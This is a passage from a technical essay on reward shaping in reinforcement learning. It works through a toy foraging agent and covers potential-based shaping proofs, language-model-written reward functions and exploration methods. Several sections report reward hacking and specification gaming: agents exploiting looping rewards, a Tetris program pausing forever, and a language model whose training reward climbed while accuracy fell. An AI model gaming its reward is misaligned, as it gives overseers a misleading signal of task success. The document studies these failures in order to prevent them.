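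Wang and colleagues call this failure reward flooding. The other frequent failure in their audit was misunderstanding the environment's code, such as using the wrong number for an action or looking up information that doesn't exist. A bonus tied to the wrong action number may reward the wrong behaviour or never be given, like a food reward whose code never runs. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to guide the agent. The coding errors seem the easiest to prevent. When the prompt listed every action and every available piece of information, all the first and final functions passed an automatic check for such errors.

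The researchers compared agents without shaping, agents with a reward that the language model wrote in one attempt, and agents with a reward that it revised after short trial runs. The researchers also wrote rewards by hand. Each figure is the average success rate over the last 100 episodes, across ten training runs.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
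| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most on tasks where agents without it almost never succeeded. On the last three tasks in the table, which agents could already solve at least some of the time without shaping, the one-attempt rewards made performance worse. LavaGap is the task most like foraging, because the agent has to get past lava to reach its goal. A low success rate there could mean either that agents walked into the lava or that they avoided it.

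Results on DoorKey-8×8 varied between one-attempt reward functions with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find out how much of this was due to chance in training, Wang and colleagues trained five reward functions with five random seeds each. The choice of reward function accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation, with a confidence interval from 66 to 100. With the swinging pole in the previous section, by contrast, one run in five failed even though the costs were the same. Some of the bad reward functions on DoorKey may only have slowed learning, without making the wrong policy optimal.

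### What the revision added

In the revised condition, the researchers ran up to three rounds of 500 trial episodes. A program flagged possible reward hacking when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent. It flagged weak shaping when the success rate was below 10 per cent and the average reward below 0.1. The language model then received its old code, the results and the warnings, and wrote a new version.

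Much of the jump from 58 to 98 per cent seems to come from telling the model what can go wrong in general, rather than from the warnings. In the control experiments, giving the model only the two numbers and asking it to do better led to 68.6 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common failures, without saying which one had occurred, raised these to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent.

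A stricter comparison gave the first attempt the same list and full description of the environment. Across three language models and two tasks, revision then changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with the better prompt, first attempts were not always reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 but only 62.7 per cent on KeyCorridor.

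The hacking detector also gave false alarms. Two of the robot tasks required the agent to run or hop forward and had no success condition, so the success rate was always zero, even when the average return was around 2,000. The detector reported reward hacking in every round, and in response the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the researchers switched the detector off, although they compared only three runs with the detector and three without. A high reward with a low task score is a good reason to check what the agent is doing, but it doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, particularly early in training.

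### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Language models also go through reinforcement learning after their initial training, often with a reward that a program can check, such as whether code passes a unit test. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes failures in such training on one or a few graphics processors, including a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Similarly, an agent's reward curve can look healthy after the agent has stopped eating.

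Verma's book is a practitioner's account of particular runs, so it is better evidence that the problem still occurs than of how often it occurs. The book also gives a reason to be careful with the task metric. In another case, the ranking from a comparison on 36 test samples changed when Verma expanded the test to 500. A designer who trusted the smaller test might have blamed or praised the wrong reward.

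When reward rises but test results fall, Verma recommends checking each reward component separately and auditing what the model does. One remedy in the book is a correctness gate, which makes the other rewards depend on a correct answer. The equivalent in the foraging problem would be to accumulate the progress rewards and give them to the agent only when it eats, so that an agent that paces forever gets no reward.

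The gate doesn't quite solve the pacing problem. When the agent is already close to the food, pacing still adds about 1 per step to the reward it eventually collects, so eating after t steps is worth roughly (t + 30)γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, this is 30 if the agent eats at once and rises to about 49.5 if it paces for 70 steps first, so the agent now eats, but late. Capping the total progress reward at 2 would remove the reason to wait, because each step of delay would then reduce the value of the food and the saved-up rewards by more than pacing could add.

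### Which cases resemble hiding

| Case | Cause | Learning method | Kind of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Progress pays again after a ride back | Sarsa(λ) | Observation in an experiment |
| Soccer robot | Every touch of the ball pays | Unspecified | Anecdote |
| CoastRunners boat | Targets reappear and pay again | Reinforcement learning, algorithm unnamed | Observation in an experiment |
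| DoorKey agent | Every step forward pays | PPO | Example from a controlled study |
| Verma's language model | Reward and accuracy move apart | Reinforcement learning after initial training | Practitioner's report |
| Tetris program | Pausing prevents a loss | Search, without reinforcement learning | Demonstration |
| Road Runner agent | Dying avoids the next level | Deep reinforcement learning | Observation in an experiment |

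Only the Tetris program fully hid, by choosing a safe state and staying there to avoid a loss. The walking character described earlier, which learned to balance without taking a step, is also a close match, and its survival bonus makes it more like the agent in the shelter than the Tetris program is. The Road Runner agent also avoided future risk, but by dying. A larger death penalty might therefore have helped it, but would make a hiding agent worse.

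The bicycle, the soccer robot, the boat and the DoorKey agent resemble hiding only in that a repeatable reward competed with the task. Avoiding death played no obvious part, and lowering a death penalty would not have stopped them. Their designers would have had to stop the loop from yielding reward. Verma's falling accuracy resembles hiding even less, since it shares only the mismatch between reward and task and has nothing that corresponds to a shelter or a dangerous trip.

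## Potential-based shaping: what it guarantees and what it leaves unsolved

A designer can reward progress towards food without making it profitable to pace back and forth, as long as the agent pays for every step back. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the right charge in their 1999 paper, the one with the vibrating soccer robot. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and every move from s to s′ earns an extra

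γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward.

In the earlier example, food worth 30 ends the episode and lies ten safe steps from the shelter, and a flat reward of 2 for each outward step made pacing the best policy. Potential-based shaping could instead use a potential that rises by 2 per cell, from 0 at the shelter to 2 in the next cell and 4 in the one after. The first step out then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2 − 0 = 1.98, and the step back gives 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2. The step back comes one step later, so it is discounted to −1.98, and the round trip adds up to exactly 0. Pacing at the shelter door therefore has a return of 0, while walking to the food has a return of 27.4, all of it from the food.

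Further out, the agent loses a little reward by wasting time. In a cell with potential 10, it loses 0.1 for each step it stands still and about 0.2 for a step out and back. These losses gradually cancel the progress rewards it earned for reaching that cell. If it stood there forever, it would lose 10, which is everything it gained on the way. An agent that goes on to the food loses its progress rewards all at once. The potential drops from 18 in the last cell to 0 at the food, so the final step gives a reward of 30 − 18 = 12.

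### Why the best action stays the same

The proof takes only a few lines, and Klassen sets it out step by step. The optimal Q-values of the original problem satisfy

Q\*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′,·)]

where E is the average over everything that can happen after the action. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(max Q\*(s′,·) − Φ(s′))]

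The first three terms inside the average are the shaped reward. In the last bracket, Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so subtracting it after taking the maximum gives the same result as subtracting it from each Q-value first. Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) therefore appears on the left for the current state and on the right for the next one, which makes the line the equation that defines the optimal Q-values of the shaped problem. When γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the shaped optimal Q-values are the original ones minus Φ(s).

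Shaping lowers every optimal Q-value in a state by the same amount, and the action that was highest before is still highest.

Adding up the discounted shaping rewards along a path gives the same result. Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. Over an endless run the first term goes to zero, and the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The result therefore covers bad policies as well as the best one. Klassen notes that potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

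Without discounting, the proof needs the same condition as the convergence theorem, that every policy reaches a terminal state in the end.

### If hiding is optimal, it stays optimal

In the standard foraging problem with F = 10, hiding forever is worth 100, and making one trip before hiding is worth 89. If the designer gives the shelter a potential of c, these become 100 − c and 89 − c, so no value of c closes the gap of 11. When the reward makes hiding the best policy, potential-based shaping leaves it the best. The designer has to make some other kind of change, such as raising F above 22.2 or cutting the effective loss from dying, K, from 200 to below 90. Shaping can help only if foraging is already better and the agent hasn't learned that yet.

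A good potential can even help an agent learn more quickly to hide. Klassen points out that if Φ equals the optimal value of every state, all the optimal values in the shaped problem are zero, which would make learning easy. The agent can then identify the best action from the average immediate reward, without looking ahead. At F = 10, the shelter's optimal value is 100. If its potential is also 100, staying gives a shaped reward of 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, while a trip gives −11 on average.

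At F = 30 the optimal value is about 164.2. A trip now yields 0 on average and staying yields −0.64, so the same method directs the agent towards the food. But this small margin doesn't protect the agent from bad luck. If a greedy learner with this perfect potential, α = 0.1 and all Q-values starting at zero dies on its first trip, its Q-value for foraging drops to −26.4. It then stays in the shelter for about 530 steps before trying again, which is longer than an episode.

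Designers rarely know the optimal values, of course. If they did, they wouldn't need the agent to learn anything.

### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or scaling by a positive number may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the problem. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that this half of the theorem relies on being free to choose the transition probabilities. For every added reward that lacks the potential form, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy, but it may do no harm in the designer's own environment.

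The flat progress reward, for example, isn't potential-based, but below about 0.6 per outward step it still leaves eating as the best policy. A designer who knows the map can check such a reward by value iteration. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes, for each task, the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. Potential-based shaping is useful mainly when the map is unknown, because it is safe without a check.

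### Endings need a potential of zero

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return. In the theory, a dead agent stays in the terminal state forever and receives γΦ − Φ on every step, which cancels this term exactly. A real training program stops at death, so the agent never receives those later rewards and the term remains. Because the agent can influence how its episode ends, the term can change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits Eck and colleagues with noticing the problem in 2016 and Grzes with fixing it in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

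In the foraging problem, a potential of 50 for death adds 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 to the reward on the fatal step. That cuts K from 200 to 150.5.

| Potential of death | K | Food must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150.5 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 200 | 22.2 |
| −50 | 249.5 | 27.7 |

The last row shows the more likely mistake, which is to give death a low potential because it is a bad state. The reward already contains the death penalty, so the low potential penalizes death a second time. With F = 25 the agent should forage, but this shaping makes hiding optimal.

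When an episode ends only because of a 500-step limit set for the program's convenience, the last update should use the next state's ordinary potential. Setting that potential to zero would add a spurious penalty or bonus to the agent's last action.

Because terminal states have a potential of zero, even a constant potential on all living states has an effect. If the constant is C, shaping adds −(1−γ)C to the reward for each step the agent survives and −C to the reward for the fatal step. With C = 100, this cancels the survival bonus of 1 and raises the death penalty from 100 to 200. This is the equivalence between bonuses and death penalties described earlier, and K is 200 before and after. Potential-based shaping can move any amount of reward between the bonus and the penalty, but it can't change K.

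### The first experiments

Ng and colleagues tried their method on two grid worlds, which Klassen describes. In one, the start and the goal are in opposite corners of a square grid, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction, so an agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. They therefore estimated the value of a cell as minus its distance from the goal, in moves, divided by 0.8. They tested both this estimate and half of it as the potential.

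With the full estimate, a step closer to the goal gives a reward of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a step farther from it gives −2.25. Away from the walls, an agent that heads for the goal averages 0 per step, and one that heads the other way averages −2. The original reward was −1 per step in both cases, so an agent had to learn which direction was better from what happened much later.

In the second grid world, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps to the goal, so each new flag raised the potential by t/5. The researchers also tried a more finely tuned version.

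According to a summary by Forbes and colleagues, this kind of shaping helped the agent learn to reach a series of goals faster. However, the worlds contained no danger and every step carried a penalty, so an agent had no incentive to stay away from the goals. The experiments are evidence that a rough estimate of distance can speed up the search for a route, but they provide little evidence about agents that have learned to avoid the trip because of danger.

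### Shaping is a choice of starting values

In tabular Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. In the 2003 research note *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each Q-value higher by the state's potential, Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts throughout training.

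The proof is by induction. At the start neither table has changed, so the claim holds. Now assume that it has held up to some step, and let the agent move from s to s′. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the gap between the shaped learner's target and its old estimate. The other learner's best Q-value in s′ is higher by Φ(s′), which raises its target by γΦ(s′), and its old estimate is higher by Φ(s), so its gap also changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The two gaps are therefore equal, and so are the next updates.

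The two tables still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state. A rule that depends only on differences between Q-values therefore picks the same actions from either table. Greedy choice, ε-greedy exploration and the Boltzmann rule, which smoothly favours higher Q-values, all have this property. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and recommends setting the initial Q-values instead of changing the reward. Shaping may still be useful for continuous states, where there is no table to initialise.

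Potentials that change over time can also preserve the best policy, but Forbes and colleagues report that Devlin and Kudenko proved that no choice of starting Q-values can reproduce their effect.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to learn it. Wiewiora cites the finding that the time to reach a goal can grow exponentially when Q-values start below their optimal level, and warns that a badly chosen Φ can have the same effect.

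This can easily happen in the ten-step walk to food. A designer could define the potential as 2 for each step of progress toward the food, as above, or as −2 for each step remaining, which looks like the same advice.

| | 2 per step already walked | −2 per step still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of the shelter | 0 | −20 |
| Reward for staying in the shelter | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reward for the first step out | 1.98 | 2.18 |
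| Reward for the last step, with food | 12 | 32 |
| Value of staying forever | 0 | 20 |
| Value of walking to the food | 27.4 | 47.4 |

Walking is better by 27.4 in both columns, as the theorem requires. But in the second column the agent receives 0.2 for every step it stays put, which traps greedy learners just as a survival bonus does. With random tie-breaking, half of the greedy learners that start with Q-values of zero stay on their first move and never leave. In the first column staying gives no reward, so the tie remains until the agent eventually steps out and is rewarded for it.

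So a potential meant to draw the agent towards food can make it hide instead, even when the reward favours eating. Adding 20 to the potential of every living state fixes this, since it turns the second version into the first. Ng and colleagues could safely use negative distances in their first grid world because it had no discounting, so an agent earned no shaping reward for standing still.

### Advice that isn't a potential

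Someone who knows the task may find it easier to say "going out is good" than to give every state a number. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential automatically. Their method reverses the sign of the advice, treats the result as a reward, and learns a second table of values from it while the agent trains. This table has an entry for each action in each state and serves as the potential.

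Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the argument that this method leaves the best policy unchanged. A potential that depends on the action lowers the Q-values in a state by different amounts for different actions, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares them. Because the potential keeps changing, the agent has to add back its current value. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that only the initial value mattered, and that if it was zero there was nothing to add.

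Behboudian and colleagues tested the point on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that rewarded every move away from it. The original method didn't converge to the best policy, even when they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5. A corrected version did converge, but when the advice was good, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The learned potential kept falling during training, so adding back its latest value took away more than the shaping had given, which discouraged the moves the adviser recommended.

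Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one table from the task reward and another from the advice. It uses both to choose actions, with a weight on the advice that falls from 1 to 0 during training. After that, it uses only the table learned from the task reward. Behboudian and colleagues found that PIES reached the best policy despite the bad adviser, and that with good advice it beat plain SARSA on a 20 × 20 grid and on balancing a pole.

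For a foraging agent this looks like a sensible use of advice. If the designer recommends going out, the agent makes trips early on and gets realistic Q-values for them. Once the advice has faded, it should keep foraging at F = 30 and go back to hiding at F = 10, and the designer can learn something about the reward from a return to hiding. It is hard to choose how fast the weight should fall. On the small grid, the best setting removed bad advice over about 5 episodes and good advice over about 50, so a designer who isn't sure whether the advice is good doesn't know which to use. Forbes and colleagues also object that PIES preserves the best policy only by switching the shaping off for part of the training.

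### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

Many designers add bonuses for visiting new or surprising states, to help the agent find a sparse reward. But an agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next can get stuck watching a screen of random images, much as the boat in CoastRunners got stuck in its lagoon. These bonuses depend on what the agent has seen before, so a potential that depends only on the current state can't express them.

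Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on almost anything, including the agent's whole history. Summing the shaping rewards along a path leaves some terms that don't cancel. In their extension, the best policies stay the same if the expected value of those terms doesn't depend on the action the agent is about to take.

The simplest method that meets the condition gives the bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step of the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. The bonus must not depend on the agent's later actions, which holds for most exploration bonuses. Because the subtraction comes so late, the agent is slow to learn that the bonuses cancel out, and they guide it in the meantime.

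The final penalty that offsets earlier shaping bonuses can grow far larger than their sum. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of its first ten steps, with γ = 0.99. The penalty on the last step is about 26 if the episode lasts 100 steps and about 1,440 if it lasts 500.

This could backfire in the foraging problem. A forager's episodes nearly always end in death, so the deduction for earlier bonuses nearly always falls on the fatal step. A table with two entries keeps no record of those bonuses, so the agent can't distinguish the deduction from an extra penalty for dying. Forbes and colleagues mention a related worry, that steady positive bonuses may at first teach an agent that places near the end of an episode are bad. They suggest subtracting the average bonus, so that the final deduction is zero on average. They also describe a more general family of methods that subtracts each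 bonus at a chosen later step. In tests on the DoorKey grid and on cliff walking, their methods kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

### A running humanoid

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used small problems. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). They trained the robot with PPO in three ways, ten runs each: with the basic rewards alone, with direct rewards for an upright body, a good height and symmetrical joints, and with the same three quantities as potentials.

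The potentials sped up learning only marginally. Their main benefit was that the designers no longer had to tune the weights so carefully. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct rewards made the robot run worse, whereas the potential-based versions were far less sensitive to the weights. The direct reward also held the robot closer to its target height of 0.60 metres, which the designers had guessed. The robot ran at 0.596 metres with the direct reward and at 0.639 metres with the potential.

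However, they left the discount factor out of the shaping reward, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because training was unstable with it, and they acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. Compared with the proper formula, the agent gets an extra (1−γ)Φ(s′) on each step, which is 1 per cent of the direct reward at γ = 0.99.

That may not matter much for a running robot, but it can change a forager's best policy. If all living states have a potential of 100 and the discount is left out, the agent is no longer penalised for surviving a step but still loses an extra 100 when it dies. K rises from 200 to 300 and the foraging threshold from 22.2 to 33.3. At F = 30, this 1 per cent adjustment makes hiding the best policy.

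### A shaped Q-learner that gave up its reward

The closest recent case to a hiding forager is in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a study of learning under safety rules that tested shaping on a 15 × 15 grid called Colour Bomb Gridworld V2. The agent earns 1 whenever it enters a coloured square, then continues from a random starting square. Each episode lasts 250 steps, and one action in ten is random. The agent must also obey a safety rule about what to do after entering certain squares, such as staying there for one more step. A small automaton tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule, and the automaton's current stage is part of the agent's state.

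One learner in the study is ordinary tabular Q-learning with a penalty of 10 times a safety cost subtracted from the reward. In the main experiments, without shaping, it earned about 22.7 per episode and kept the rule about 95 per cent of the time, below the target of 99 per cent.

Goodall and Belardinelli then added potentials for the automaton's stages to the cost. A high potential means danger, so moving closer to a violation has a higher cost. They compared two ways of setting the potentials. The first used value iteration over the automaton, with higher values near a violation. With these potentials, the learner collapsed to the safest possible policy and earned no reward. The second set each stage's potential to the number of stages between it and the starting stage, which encourages a quick return to the start. This improved both safety and reward.

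This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the best policy under the shaped reward but not where a finite training run will end up. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to unstable learning and to how sensitive the balance between penalty and reward is to small changes in the costs. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests a more specific explanation. Potentials in the cost act on the reward with the opposite sign and ten times the size, so the first method is like starting with very low Q-values in states where the rule is at risk of being broken. A learner that starts this way may avoid those states for so long that it never finds out how much reward lies beyond them. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it would be a form of the hot stove effect in which the learner avoids states without first having a bad outcome there.

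The set-up may also have failed to meet the theorem's conditions. The paper doesn't give the potential of a violation under the first method. If a violation ends the episode and has a nonzero potential, the shaping changes the real penalty, as in the example where death had a potential of −50. Oddly, the second method worked even though it gives a violation an infinite potential. No table can store that, so the code presumably used some finite number instead. The paper also describes the rule's automaton inconsistently, with 22 stages in one place and 4 in another.

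Even with 22 stages, the problem has only 4,950 states, which is small enough for value iteration. Running it on the reward with and without the potentials would show whether earning nothing had become the best policy or the learner had failed to find a better one.

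## Changing exploration, starting values and penalties over training

If value iteration shows that foraging is the best policy and the agent still hides, the designer can keep the final reward and change how the agent learns. Most of these changes have no lasting effect if the reward favours hiding.

### Optimistic starting values

The easiest remedy is to start every Q-value above the most the agent could earn. With b = 0 and F = 30, foraging forever is worth about 156, so both Q-values could start at 200. A death on the first trip lowers the Q-value for foraging to 170. The agent then stays in the shelter, but staying earns no reward, so the Q-value for staying shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step. After 163 steps it is below 170, and the agent goes out again without needing any random actions. When the Q-values started at zero, a greedy learner never left the shelter again after the same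 death.

This works only if the value of staying can fall below whatever the death has left for foraging. A low starting value or a survival bonus can prevent that:

| Survival bonus | Starting value | Foraging after one death | Staying falls towards | Steps before the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 170 | 0 | 163 |
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 916 |
| 0 | 10 | −1 | 0 | Never goes out |
| 1 | 200 | 170 | 100 | 357 |
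| 1 | 120 | 98 | 100 | Never goes out |

Even with a starting value of 200, a survival bonus of 1 means that a few unlucky deaths can push the value of foraging below that of staying. Four deaths with no safe trip between them reduce the value of foraging to about 97, and the value of staying never falls that low. Without the bonus, it would take eleven such deaths. Optimistic starting values therefore suit a small table and a reward with no survival bonus.

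Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, require a starting value at or above the true optimum for every action in every state. For rewards between 0 and 1, a designer who knows nothing else can always use 1/(1−γ). The equivalent in the foraging problem, where the reward per step is at most 30, is 3,000. This value meets the requirement but makes learning slow. A greedy agent spends about 2,700 steps in the shelter and dies at least 23 times before the value of staying has fallen from 3,000 to 200.

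*ReversedQ* (2026) modifies a tabular algorithm whose starting values were twice the highest return possible in the environment. The paper reports that halving them to that maximum had "a big impact".

A designer who has recorded a successful run can be more selective about which starting values to set. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) sets part of a Q-table from a single demonstration in FrozenLake, a small maze with a reward only at the end. This steers exploration towards states near the demonstrated route. In the foraging problem, a designer might use a demonstration to set the starting value of foraging to 30 and leave the value of staying at zero. With b = 0, a greedy agent would then keep foraging after two fatal trips in a row, but not after three. A successful demonstration contains no deaths, so the agent can't learn from it how dangerous the route is.

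### Waiting for more evidence

The learner can also wait for more than one outcome before updating a value. Strehl and colleagues analyse two algorithms that do this. R-MAX keeps an action's optimistic value until the agent has tried the action m times, then estimates its rewards and risks from those tries and plans with the estimates. Delayed Q-learning also waits for m tries, then replaces the old value with the average of the m targets plus a small bonus, but only if this lowers the value by enough.

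For a suitable m, both algorithms act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps, with high probability. The bounds on that number are too large to help plan a training run. They grow with 1/(1−γ)⁶ for R-MAX and 1/(1−γ)⁸ for Delayed Q-learning, or 10¹² and 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.99. According to the paper, such worst-case bounds can be too conservative in practice.

In the foraging problem, where the true risk of a fatal trip is 10 per cent, the chance that R-MAX wrongly learns to hide is easy to calculate. At F = 30, it makes this mistake if more than 23 per cent of its first m trips are fatal, or more than 13 per cent with a survival bonus of 1.

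| Trips before the first estimate | Average deaths | Learns to hide, b = 0 | Learns to hide, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7% | 26% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 200 | 20 | Almost never | About 7% |

R-MAX learns about each action only from its first m tries, so it never corrects the error from an unlucky sample. The survival bonus makes this a serious problem because it brings the values of hiding and foraging so close that the agent needs hundreds of trips to tell which is higher.

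### More random actions

An ordinary ε-greedy agent can learn to leave the shelter if it makes enough random trips. Suppose b = 1 and the agent has hidden for so long that its estimate for staying has reached 100, while its estimate for foraging is still zero. On average, the foraging estimate passes 100 after 26 trips, which take about 520 steps at ε = 0.1 and 5,200 at ε = 0.01. The agent dies an average of 2.6 times over those trips at either setting, so a larger ε speeds up learning without reducing the number of deaths.

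Many designers start ε at 1 and shrink it steadily. If it shrinks too fast, the random trips stop before the estimate has recovered, and distance makes this much worse. Suppose the table favours turning back at every step, so that the agent can reach the food only by a run of random steps. To expect even one visit over the whole of training, the designer has to let ε halve no faster than this:

| Distance to the food | Steps for ε to halve |
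|---|---|
| 5 steps | 190 |
| 10 steps | 13,000 |
| 20 steps | 28 million |

Slower decay is worth trying first when the food is close, and it is hopeless at 20 steps.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool built around a small grid world, includes tests of different values of ε. Q-learning still converged at ε = 1, because it learns about the greedy policy even when the agent acts at random. In a run of 50,000 episodes at ε = 0.3, the remaining errors were in states far from the start, which the agent rarely visited. In the foraging problem, however, an agent that acts at random dies every 20 steps.

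### Starting near the food

Long routes are easier to learn if some episodes start close to the food. An agent that starts one step away and moves at random reaches the food on its first move half the time. Once it does so reliably, the designer can move the start back one step at a time, so the agent never has to find the whole route by luck. This requires a simulator that can place the agent anywhere.

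The agent also skips the danger between the shelter and its starting point. If most of the risk lies in the first few steps, it will learn that the far end of the route is valuable but still have a low estimate for setting out. When a trip is a single action, as in the basic foraging problem, it cannot be shortened.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tests a different technique, sending the agent back to the start at random moments during training, using tabular Q-learning on two small grids. Resetting sped up learning, but it would do little for a hiding agent, which is already at the start.

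### Bonuses for rarely tried actions

The designer can also direct exploration toward actions the agent has rarely tried. For example, the agent could choose the action with the highest sum of Q-value and 20/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that action. With b = 0, foraging scores −10 + 20 = 10 after one fatal trip. Staying scores 20/√n, which is below 10 once the agent has stayed five times, so the agent soon forages again.

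After two fatal trips in a row, foraging has a Q-value of −19 and a bonus of 14.1. Its score is therefore negative, while staying never scores below zero, so the agent hides permanently. A bonus that also grows slowly with the total number of steps prevents this, but the agent then keeps making occasional trips forever. Using the bonus only to choose actions leaves the reward unchanged, whereas adding it to the reward can change the best policy unless the designer uses one of the potential-based forms in the previous section.

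### The cost when every mistake is fatal

In the basic foraging problem, even a competent forager dies on one trip in ten, so exploration adds few deaths to those the task already causes. A competent agent never dies on the ledge from the SARSA example, where in each cell it can either walk on or step off and die. Food worth 30 lies at the far end, and there is no survival bonus.

With ε fixed at 0.1, about four walks in ten end in a fall, however much the agent has learned. A greedy learner whose Q-values start at 30, the most it could earn, steps off at most once in each cell. If the values start at 200, it eventually steps off eight or nine times in each cell. Here, well-chosen optimistic starting values cause far fewer falls than random exploration, but values set too high lose much of that advantage.

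One death per cell is close to the best possible for an agent that has to find the fatal actions by trying them. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies agents that don't know in advance which actions are forbidden. Each attempt reveals an exact score that determines whether the action is allowed. An agent that never repeats a known mistake makes at most one mistake per action in each state, or fewer if some actions share features. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

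They call the usual practice of penalising forbidden actions through the reward "fundamentally flawed" for learning, because it mixes a signal that is certain with one that is noisy. The eight or nine deaths per cell show the problem, since a Q-learner with α = 0.1 moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards the true value after each death. But their argument holds only if forbidden actions are always forbidden. A foraging trip is fatal only one time in ten, and an agent that ruled out trips after its first death would hide forever.

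Reboul and colleagues also show where optimism explores badly. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among many doors, most of which end the episode at once. An optimistic agent keeps trying the doors at the start, because each untried one might lead to the highest possible return. It could instead take a slightly less rewarding route and test equivalent doors at the end, when ending the episode would lose little reward.

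### Penalties that grow during training

A designer can keep the full death penalty but introduce it gradually, so that early deaths don't suppress the agent's first attempts. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues provide the best evidence for this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). They trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross ground with obstacles. The robot was rewarded for moving forward and penalized for falling, with smaller terms for effort and head movement. Before training, it was far more likely to fall than to walk, and it tended to learn to stand still.

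Their method learns a separate value estimate for each part of the reward, and the policy uses the weighted sum. This let them measure each part's influence on the robot's choices by calculating how much the next policy update would change without it. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The robot wasn't moving, and its estimates of future forward progress were close to zero. As it improved, the forward reward came to have more influence than the penalty.

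MacGlashan and colleagues then started the weight on falling at 0.01 and raised it to nearly 1 over about a million training updates. Across ten runs, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 updates than robots with a constant weight. The method eventually produced good policies without the schedule too, so the experiment shows that the schedule sped up learning, not that it can keep an agent from hiding permanently. The learner was also a neural network with continuous actions, and the evidence here includes no comparable test with a Q-table.

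Changing the penalty changes the objective, but the Q-values already learned still reflect the old objective. Suppose b = 0, F = 30 and D = 1 early in training. Foraging is then worth about 247, and staying in the shelter for one step before foraging is worth about 244. If D suddenly rises to 100, the true values drop to about 156 and 154. After the next death or two, the learned value of foraging falls below the outdated value of staying, so a greedy agent spends roughly 450 steps in the shelter before its updates correct the value of staying. If D rises gradually, exploration has time to correct that value.

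Estimating food and deaths separately avoids much of this delay. For foraging, one table would hold the value of future food, about 248, and the other the expected discounted number of deaths, about 0.92. With D = 100, the agent can calculate the total as 248 − 100 × 0.92 = 156 without new experience. However, both estimates describe only the current policy, so they don't show what the agent could earn after adapting to the new penalty.

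Both tables must use the same next action in their updates. If each uses its own best action, the food values are calculated as if the agent will go out next time, and the death values as if it will never go out again. Staying then has a value of about 245 and foraging 238, so the agent hides even though the reward favours foraging.

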